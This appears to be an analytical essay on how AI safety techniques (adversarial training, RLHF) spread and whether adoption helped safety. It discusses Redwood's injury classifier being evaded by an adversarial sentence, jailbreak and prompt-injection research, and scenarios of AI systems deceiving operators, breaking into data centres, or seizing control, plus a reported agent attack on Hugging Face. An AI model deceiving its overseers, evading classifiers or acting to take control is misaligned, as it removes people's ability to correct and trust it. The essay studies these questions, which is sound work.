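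The team used a fictional injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model took three sentences of a story and generated the next. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. After training the classifier on ordinary stories, the team ran three rounds of collecting examples that it misclassified, and added each round's examples to the training data. In the first round, contractors wrote the examples unaided. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that suggested changes of wording.

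| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The classifier blocked any continuation with a score above about 0.18 percent, where a higher score meant that an injury was more likely. This very low threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked the remaining ones about as much as unfiltered text. The threshold did more to limit missed injuries than adversarial training, which left their number unchanged.

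Doubling the time an attacker needs is a weak result for a project that aimed to build a system that never fails, though it would please many security teams. A few months later, the team wrote in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen well short of this aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. One of the researchers had needed only about 40 minutes to get past the filter with a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier scored at 0.10 percent.

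The team suspected that its instructions to contractors were partly to blame. Contractors had to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had died the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on the most blatant failures. It may also have learned to recognize the contractors' style, which would make it look more robust than it was. Redwood Research did not conclude from the project that adversarial training cannot work, because better choices might have produced a better result.

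The team's most important criticism of the task was that a small model could let an injury through because it did not understand the sentence. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. The team worried most about catastrophes that require skill, such as a system breaking into its own data centre and feeding false information to the operators. Redwood had removed the small-change limit and kept the worst-case search, but its test, like the usual accuracy benchmarks for distribution shift, mostly measured competence rather than goals.

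Adversarial robustness still passes the fourth check, because safety researchers kept working on the open problem. Redwood moved to simpler tasks that a program could verify, and again let the adversary use any input.

### Language models and the missing limit

Much of the field has since turned to language models, where it studies jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content its developer tried to prevent) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

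They observe that researchers now study realistic attackers, as critics had wanted, but that this has made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Image tests have correct labels, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that filters answers in the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

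Researchers also have not agreed on limits for the attacker, who can write any prompt and, in some studies, retrain the model. Automated searches found the worst changes to an image better than people did, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find the worst prompts for language models. A defence that survives an automated search may therefore not have faced a strong attack. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

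Language-model research therefore has the same weak evaluations as the older field, although it has not adopted that field's narrow rule. The paper answers the objection that newer models are harder to attack by arguing that average behaviour may have improved while the worst case has barely changed, since most models still produce harmful content under attack. That judgement covered the models available in early 2025, but the distinction between average and worst-case behaviour applies to any later claim of progress, because a lower rate of successful attacks does not show that the attacks that still succeed are harmless.

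Rando and colleagues want each paper to say whether it studies a real security threat or tries to advance scientific understanding. For the second purpose, they recommend small, formal problems like the small-change test. Carlini, one of the co-authors, had helped design the 2018 contest that removed the limit on attackers. Seven years later, he and his colleagues recommended limits again so that researchers could measure progress. They concede that a well-defined problem may still be very hard, as the small-change test has been. Researchers who adopt a new limit will also have to say which real failures fall within it, as Gilmer and colleagues asked.

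## What counts of published papers show about motives

Gilmer and colleagues judged the motives behind adversarial-example research by reading more than fifty papers. A field that publishes thousands of papers a year is too large to read this way, so other researchers have counted papers using keywords, citation maps and language models. Such counts can show how widely people use a method, but they are a poorer guide to why people use it, because they rely on visible features such as a paper's topic, its authors' employers and funders, the reasons the authors state or the scores they report. Of these, only the stated reasons and reported scores correspond to any of the four checks, namely the first two.

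### Searching by topic

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's Map of Science groups papers into clusters by their citations. Toner and Acharya narrowed these clusters down in four steps.

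1. They drew up keywords from three documents that summarized safety research. The list included "adversarial example", "safe exploration", "transparency" and "human feedback".
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and health records. This left 13.
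4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and kept a cluster if at least 40 percent of the sample seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

One of the three documents listed distributional shift as a robustness problem, alongside adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use the term across many areas of machine learning. This was sensible, but their count probably misses much of the research on generalizing to shifted data. A history of AI safety published in July 2026 had the same problem with "interpretability". The bare word matched so many general machine learning papers that the compiler dropped it from the search, and the number of matching papers fell severalfold. Keyword searches therefore work worst for the ideas that have spread furthest,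 where a loss of safety motivation is most likely.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share of relevant papers | Most-cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79 to 96% | Two early papers on adversarial examples |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79 to 86% | A 2014 paper on visualizing image networks |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 56 to 81% | A 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations |

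The range for reward learning is wide partly because the report gives two figures for the same cluster, 81 percent in the main text and 56 percent in the appendix. "Relevant" refers only to a paper's topic, so a paper on adversarial examples counted as relevant whether its author feared a catastrophe or wanted a publication.

Toner and Acharya did form an impression of motives from their reading. They found reward learning an awkward fit for AI safety, because much of the work in those clusters seemed to have other purposes, such as making robots respond better to individual users. The three most-cited works in those clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, long before Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons. Many of the roboticists who did this work probably never had a safety motivation. Toner and Acharya suggested a legal motive for interpretability research. The European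 Union came a close second to the United States in this area, and its 2016 privacy law may have led researchers to expect that companies would have to explain automated decisions.

They also found a separate cluster of 1,268 papers about AI risk and the future of AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was its second most-cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The paper was meant to bring safety problems into machine learning, but it appeared alongside books about superintelligence, outside the eight technical clusters. This suggests that many people working on the technical topics did not take their questions from the safety literature, though a paper can influence researchers outside its own cluster.

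The report appeared in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its reward-learning clusters are mostly about robots, so they cannot show what happened to preference learning after companies began using it for chatbots.

### Growth outside the safety organisations

A more recent count covers the years when these techniques became standard. In 2026, a small team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the total. Its share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

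The team then searched the text of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could obtain (about 16 percent) had one. The number of papers with a tie had grown thirtyfold, but the number with no known tie had grown from 4 to 804.

The fall from 56 to 16 percent starts from only nine papers in 2019, so one paper more or less would have moved the starting figure by 11 points. The team also estimates that it missed about a tenth of the ties, and a fixed list will tend to miss new organisations. Neither problem could account for 804 papers, so most of the growth did come from people outside the listed organisations.

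This growth could mean that the original questions have spread. A university group with no safety funding might test whether a weak judge can catch a stronger model's lies, the kind of work Amodei and colleagues hoped to encourage in 2016. It could also mean that the questions have become diluted. Another group might fine-tune a chatbot that users like better and call it "aligned", in the sense now common in textbooks. A model given only the abstracts could put both papers in the safety class.

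The breakdown by subject gives some support to dilution. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the safety papers, alignment training for 457 and adversarial robustness for 298, and people also study all three for accuracy or commercial use. Scalable oversight accounts for 164, scheming and deception for 34, and methods for controlling a model that may be working against its developers for only 9. But conference papers are a biased sample. Much safety research appears in preprints, workshops and blog posts, where the rarer subjects may be better represented.

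The classification cannot settle the matter because the team did not score how relevant each paper is to catastrophic risk. It considered this but found that language models rate relevance poorly and that people sometimes disagree. The model did rate how centrally each paper addresses safety, but an abstract can overstate or conceal an author's purpose. For example, a classifier that read the abstract of the risk extrapolation paper would have missed the safety argument in Krueger's thesis.

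People outside the safety organisations may also want to prevent harm without describing their work as safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the divide between safety researchers and those who work on ethical problems such as bias and accountability. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a check with a language model, 6,442 papers remained. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers and linked those who had written together.

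In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the camps. But the figure was 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety or ethics. The camps also overlap in vocabulary, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists.

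Co-authorship shows who works together, but Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that ideas can spread without it. Their study still gives reason for caution about the conference count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include research on bias in AI safety if it aims to reduce harm, but the conference count classifies it separately. The size of the safety literature outside the safety organisations depends heavily on which harms are included.

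### Did RLHF stop being a safety topic?

The July 2026 history concludes that RLHF grew because it had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice. It lists 323 dated events and counts papers in 23 areas on arXiv, a public server for research papers. The RLHF search, which also covered reward models, DPO and preference optimization, found 25 papers in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025.

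The numbers are rough, but the growth is real, and RLHF clearly became standard practice. However, the search counts a paper on reward hacking the same as a paper on better product recommendations, so the total doesn't show which kind of paper caused the growth.

The number of safety-motivated papers can grow even as their share falls. Nobody has measured the real shares, but suppose 80 percent of the 2021 papers had a safety motive and only 10 percent of the 2025 papers did. The number of safety-motivated papers would still have risen from 20 to about 178. The typical RLHF researcher would no longer be motivated by safety, even though about nine times as many papers addressed the original question.

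Two other figures count against the simple form of the claim. The same history includes a search for safety papers in general, which found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. RLHF papers increased by a factor of 71, compared with 11 for safety papers, but safety research was also expanding quickly at the time. In the conference count, alignment training was the second-largest safety subject, so a language model reading the abstracts still classified hundreds of these papers as safety research. That may reflect the word "alignment" more than the authors' motives, but the same doubt applies to any conclusion drawn from labels.

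The search terms are a further problem because DPO did not exist before 2023. A search that includes it will find more papers in later years partly because researchers had a new name to use. The compiler acknowledges such weaknesses in the history's notes, advising readers to trust the shape of a curve more than its height and describing the history's explanations of cause as interpretation.

The claim is probably right about much of the literature on preference optimization. The evidence comes from reading papers such as those on KTO and SimPO, which state practical aims and report chat benchmarks. A proper test would require recording the reasons given in a random sample of each year's papers.

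### The reasons authors state

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had already done this kind of reading for machine learning as a whole in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the procedure. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, marking the qualities that each paper presented as desirable. Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

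Performance was the most common value in the papers that Birhane and colleagues studied. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that it appeared in 87 percent of the papers in the study's 2021 version. Generalization, efficiency and novelty were also common. The researchers also found that highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

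The study's latest papers date from 2019, so it is mainly of historical interest, but it describes the field that was about to adopt these techniques. Newcomers from this field were therefore likely to judge the techniques by performance. The study does not show that the authors cared only about performance. Highly cited papers may be unusual, and researchers who want a paper accepted will stress whatever they expect reviewers to reward.

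Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They hand-labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, built word lists to detect each one, and applied the lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Authors in computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. In AI-related fields, mentions of seven of the ten values increased over the decade. Researchers may have come to hold these values more strongly, or they may just have learned to promote them in their abstracts.

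The word lists did better than prompted language models on at least five of the ten values, which is a reason to check motives identified by a language model against human judgment. The ten values do not include safety. The closest are one for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, and another for effects on society, so a paper about supervising systems more capable than people might not fit any of the ten.

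### Safety scores that rise with capability

Reported scores are harder to embellish than stated reasons, and they are relevant to the second check, which is how adopters measure success. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can improve it without doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety scores rise with capability. The title is their word for presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety.

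They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. For each benchmark, let z be the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the average. Then

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The first principal component is the weighted combination of results that spreads the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights w add up to 1. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results, so a single number summarizes them fairly well.

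Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If no models are tied, it is

1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th in capability and 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 4th in safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and reversed rankings give −100 percent.

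For comparison, the twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer result.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
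| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a language-model judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% |
| Small pixel changes | Correct labels for altered images | −41.8% |
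| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The pixel test used image models, with accuracy on ordinary images as the measure of capability.

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They include MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure alignment in the sense of pleasing users. A developer who reports a higher score on them may only have built a more capable model. The small-change test for adversarial examples did better than its critics might have expected, because it measures something that general progress does not provide. Ren and colleagues warn, however, that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. They did not test interpretability or the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which lacked well-established benchmarks.

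Their explanation of safetywashing does concern motives. They suggest that people assume work by safety teams is safety work, that companies want to look responsible, and that researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to funders. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations are not evidence for them. A benchmark's author may want to reduce risk and still produce a test that more capable models do better on.

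A high correlation also does not show that a benchmark, or the research that uses it, has no value for safety. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so safety training could produce the correlation, and that people could change a benchmark's correlation by choosing different models. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist as models improve.

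A second difficulty is that Ren and colleagues compare different models, while researchers often compare methods on the same model. This difference matters for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that a measure called the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models, so it is almost useless for comparing the calibration of different models. They accept that it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model.

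The same reasoning applies to scalable oversight. GPQA's questions are hard so that researchers can study how people might get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. The important result in a debate experiment is how much the debate helps a judge who could not answer alone. Whether stronger models answer more of the questions unaided has little bearing on this. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following rules such as holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. They say that "scalable oversight" has come to describe feedback on reasoning steps and better mathematics scores. The history of process supervision supports them on this point, but adopters' misuse of the measure does not show that the original research had no safety value.

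A property can also matter for safety and improve with capability. People are better off with a medical assistant that avoids common misconceptions, even if it avoids them only because it is a more capable model. In such cases, a high correlation with capability is a reason to spend less safety funding on the problem, since ordinary progress may solve it. But this inference can fail because, as the post acknowledges, a benchmark may miss circumstances in which a more capable model is not safer. A model that answers truthfully in a test could still deceive people when it had something to gain.

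### Measuring motive directly

A study of motive could combine close reading with questions to authors. It would need a sample that does not depend on safety vocabulary, so the researchers would look for papers that use each of the six techniques under any name, including papers that cite no safety work. For a share estimated from a random sample, the number of papers needed is at most

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / m)²

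where m is the acceptable margin of error, with 95 percent confidence. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 papers. Covering six techniques in an early and a late period would take about 1,200, which is twelve times as many as Birhane's team read but still manageable.

Two readers would apply the first three checks to each full paper without seeing the authors' names, employers or funders. The researchers could use a language model to check more papers once they had tested it against the human readers. For the fourth check, the researchers would look at later work on each open problem.

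The authors would then answer questions about their reasons and could give more than one, as in Mosbach and colleagues' survey. Christiano and colleagues had both safety and practical aims in 2017, and a question that allowed only one answer would have missed one of them. The survey should ask whether the authors knew of the safety argument when they began, because people who had never heard it cannot have abandoned it. It should also ask what result would have led them to stop, because a higher score would have satisfied only those who wanted accuracy.

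People may describe their motives generously, especially to a researcher who studies safety. So the researchers running the survey could offer each author a small grant for either of two follow-up projects, one likely to raise a benchmark score and the other meant to test the original safety question. Two years later, they could check which authors had kept working on the safety question after the grant ran out.

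## Did adoption help or harm safety?

Knowing why people adopted a technique would not show whether adopting it improved safety. A company may make its models safer while trying only to improve its product, and researchers whose only goal is safety may help a company build more dangerous models.

The most extensive debate is about RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing it. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argued that alignment researchers had played a major role in advancing AI capabilities, and that the term "alignment research" had lost most of its meaning in the process.

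The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether researchers lost sight of the original problem, whether their work sped up AI capabilities, and whether it made AI systems safer. The answer to all three could be yes. For example, a method could give companies better-behaved chatbots and lead to powerful systems some months earlier, without making anyone better able to supervise those systems.

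### Why build the simple version first?

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 but never expected it to be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of a system's actions and a system might behave well only until it could do irreversible harm. He wanted to study remedies such as iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model and the next model learns from the answers. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong once it worked.

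He gave several reasons for starting with the simple version. Few people will work on fixing a method's hidden failures if nobody has built the method or seen it fail. Debate, recursive reward modeling and similar proposals also need RLHF's main ingredient, a reward learned from judgments that are expensive to collect. Somebody also has to learn how to turn such ideas into working systems. A safety community that avoided everything useful to industry might avoid engineering altogether and be unable to carry out its own plans.

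The later steps took longer than he had hoped. He had aimed to apply RLHF to language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a first version of amplification by the end of that year, and both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He had also expected debate and similar methods to start working with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work in the discussion under his post, because researchers could have let others build RLHF and spent the time on something that worked with small models.

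Christiano also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He wanted each project to show that it addressed an important failure, for example by training systems to answer correctly where human judges can't easily check the answer and no other feedback exists. The main attractions of KTO and SimPO were cheaper labels and higher chat scores, which would not meet that standard. So his defence of the early research does not cover most of the literature that followed.

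### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano answered the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that RLHF made little difference to profits. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He published this in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, said he was very confused by this claim. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

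Ngo offers evidence against Christiano, but it is less direct than it looks. Labelers preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times its size. Ngo understands the larger model to have already learned from human-written answers, which would make this a test of RLHF against imitation. But Ouyang and colleagues emphasized the comparison with GPT-3 itself, and InstructGPT had learned from written answers as well as preferences, so the result combines the effects of both. Ngo also reports an objection from Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of its particular labelers. He later conceded that allowing for this could greatly reduce InstructGPT's advantage.

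Habryka and Ngo both cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved erratically in early 2023, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But Habryka based his account of how Microsoft trained it on an outsider's guess. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that such an easy method would work on Sparrow, DeepMind's own chatbot. Ngo quotes him as concluding that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But he was comparing Sparrow with raw networks that had no such training, so the evidence shows that some kind of fine-tuning was essential, but not how much worse imitation alone would have been. Preference training probably had a real advantage, since companies kept using it when they could have stopped at imitation.

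Habryka and Christiano also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Habryka guessed that the release had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go disproportionately to the most advanced systems and because the release had started a race between Microsoft and Google.

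Since Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, his figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by a few days. Neither had a way to test his guess. Besides the lost time, Habryka worried most that governments would find it harder to regulate AI with two such large companies competing to build it, and the estimates don't measure that harm.

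Whether others would have built RLHF is just as hard to settle. Christiano thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have produced it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Anthropic's team wasn't independent evidence either, because much of the team came from OpenAI.

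The history of chain-of-thought prompting gives Christiano some support. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew of the technique over a year before it became common and did not publicize it, apparently from concern about speeding up capabilities. It spread anyway. A commenter who had urged the research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the technique now doubts that this made a difference. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, adds that researchers get almost no credit for such restraint. In early 2023, his group discussed letting models think in writing but published nothing about it, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

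But if others would have built RLHF anyway, the early work did less good as well as less harm. Safety researchers then deserve credit and blame only for its arriving sooner. Christiano agreed that timing was what mattered. His defence therefore depends on the head start having helped safety research more than product development, which depends on whether safety researchers used it to take the next step.

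### Slower now, faster later

Christiano thought it unwise to try to delay AI by leaving systems worse at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax system in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

He also used the idea of an overhang, a gap between what developers could already build and what they have built, to argue that holding back RLHF would have gained less time than it seemed to:

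1. Without RLHF, people would underestimate what AI systems can do, and would invest less for a while.
2. When they discovered their mistake, they would invest rapidly, and progress would be faster and more abrupt than if they had started earlier.
3. Most of the effective safety research will happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the real failures.
4. A delay now therefore costs some of the more valuable time later.

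Suppose that avoiding RLHF would delay dangerous AI by 10 weeks but leave people 4 fewer weeks to study nearly dangerous systems. They would lose 4 of these late weeks and gain 14 early weeks, before systems are nearly dangerous. If a late week is worth three early ones, the net gain is 14 − 12, or 2 early weeks, but if it is worth four, the delay does more harm than good. Christiano concluded that the overhang cancels most of the benefit of delay, not that faster progress is good in itself.

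He made a similar point about spending. He would prefer the first AI systems capable of transforming society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. If nobody would ever spend more than $100 billion, developers could then increase their spending only tenfold, rather than a hundredfold.

Ngo objects that people can use this argument to excuse almost anything. Someone who wants to improve algorithms can assume that hardware will limit progress later, and someone who wants more investment can assume that algorithms will limit it. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every input, no input is left to limit progress. Hardware was the most plausible limit, but AI companies have since attracted enough money to expand the supply of hardware. He cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also recalls Sam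 Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing that faster algorithmic progress would use up a hardware overhang, and later hearing of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories.

Many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems could improve AI software very quickly on existing hardware. Ngo's other objection is that, if they are right, the work they justified as reducing an overhang has been bringing this rapid improvement closer.

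Several commenters defended the argument, saying that it concerns how fast progress will be once systems reach a given level, and that everyone had always accepted that systems would reach that level sooner. If they reach it earlier, the world will have fewer chips at that point, so even systems that improve themselves will do so more slowly. This correction is fair, but another commenter replied that the critical period now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, which would make the timing about as bad as possible.

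For RLHF, that last point seems the most damaging. The overhang argument holds only if hardware grows more or less on its own schedule, so that an early start means fewer chips at the critical moment. But ChatGPT increased spending on chips as well as interest in models. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and disagrees with Ngo about much else, also wrote that the overhang arguments seem bad or half-baked in retrospect.

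### The next step

Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, writes about people he worked with. He says that in 2018 safety researchers had three proposals for scalable oversight: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. Their engineering work, however, was on RLHF, which they justified as a first step. Teams led by people concerned with alignment then built large language models and added RLHF at all three leading companies, producing InstructGPT at OpenAI, Sparrow at DeepMind and an early assistant at Anthropic. Ngo thinks someone who cared only about capabilities would have done little of this work differently.

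Ngo's clearest example is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. He remembers Schulman explaining around 2021 that it could count as an alignment project because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers with safety motives joined. ChatGPT later reused WebGPT's question-and-answer format and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code. One member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Another researcher from OpenAI recalls telling everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was no good.

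For its first paper, Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. No suitable assistant existed, so its researchers built one. They argued that capable general-purpose models had made it possible to work on alignment directly. Ngo replies that they were creating the kind of system that needed aligning.

He writes that the promised next step after RLHF "never came", to a first approximation. The 2018 proposals had sought principled ways for people to check AI behaviour, but Anthropic increasingly replaced human judges with AI systems, first for feedback and then for writing tests and looking for faults. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither got very far. He concludes that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is reliably good for the world, and that people should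 stop using the term as a rallying cry.

Jessica Dai questioned in her essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) whether companies with products to sell were directing their alignment work at preventing the catastrophes they warned about.

Ngo's "never came" is too strong as a description of research. Safety researchers have tested debate with weaker judges, trained reward models on easy problems to supervise hard ones, and used approval to stop a model from setting up its own rewards. Christiano's team at OpenAI also began work on tasks where people needed a model's help with the parts. The claim is much closer to the truth about what adopters took up, because none of the widely used preference methods gives the human judge an assistant. Specialists kept working on the original question, but the success of RLHF did not lead the people who use it to take up that question.

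Ngo also offers an explanation, based on his reading of other people's motives and his own. He thinks many researchers wanted to do important, well-paid or prestigious work, and accepted weak arguments that it would help with safety. But the history would look much the same if they had made an honest bet that turned out badly. In the discussion, someone pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading critic of Christiano's approach, had praised an OpenAI paper that used RLHF to summarize text. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down under heavy optimization and had measured when it did. Ngo said this made RLHF look a little more like a reasonable bet that only seems bad in hindsight.

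### What Marks thinks the charge leaves out

Marks replied in the comments on *What just happened?* that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices had made things worse, he should change what he works on. But he did not think Ngo had shown that they had.

He defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they would not have known whether the arguments helped or whether the system had merely benefited from human labels, which RLHF also uses. They needed results from RLHF, the simpler method, for comparison. This is a strong argument for doing the experiments, but it does not show that companies had to build products with the results.

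Marks answered that point separately. He thinks progress on alignment will inevitably make AI products more valuable, because many of their most visible faults are alignment problems, and that this will bring in money for more capable systems. Even a solution to the deepest problems would probably have this effect. The speedup in capabilities from alignment research is therefore far from decisive evidence that the field was corrupted, because a successful field would have caused it too.

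Marks then listed benefits that Ngo had not counted. Current systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, although they sometimes cause a fair amount of trouble. They write out rough accounts of their reasoning that people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks without checkable answers, such as investigating another system's behaviour. Marks thinks that building AI from language models probably contributed a lot to all three benefits, and he agrees with Christiano that language models are a safer starting point than the likely alternatives.

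These benefits matter to him because he expects each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This requires that each generation not seize control, and that it be capable and honest enough to help people ensure the next one won't either. If this plan has any chance of working, modest improvements in today's models are valuable even if the same techniques would fail on a far more capable system.

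Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of this to luck and warned against inferring that the strategy was good. He also objected that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking control, so the plan would appear to be working until it failed. July's attack on Hugging Face fits both accounts, because OpenAI's agents did real damage that people could study and respond to, but the company's training had not prevented it.

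Marks suggested a comparison with engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a case where the better weapons persuade governments to spend hundreds of billions more on arms, and people who want peace come to see improving aim as their main job. Each improvement might still save some civilians, but these people would no longer be doing much to prevent war.

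Marks also acknowledged that he now publishes less, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. This weakens one benefit of commercial adoption, because a company with a profitable safety technique has a reason to keep it from its competitors, whose systems may need it just as much.

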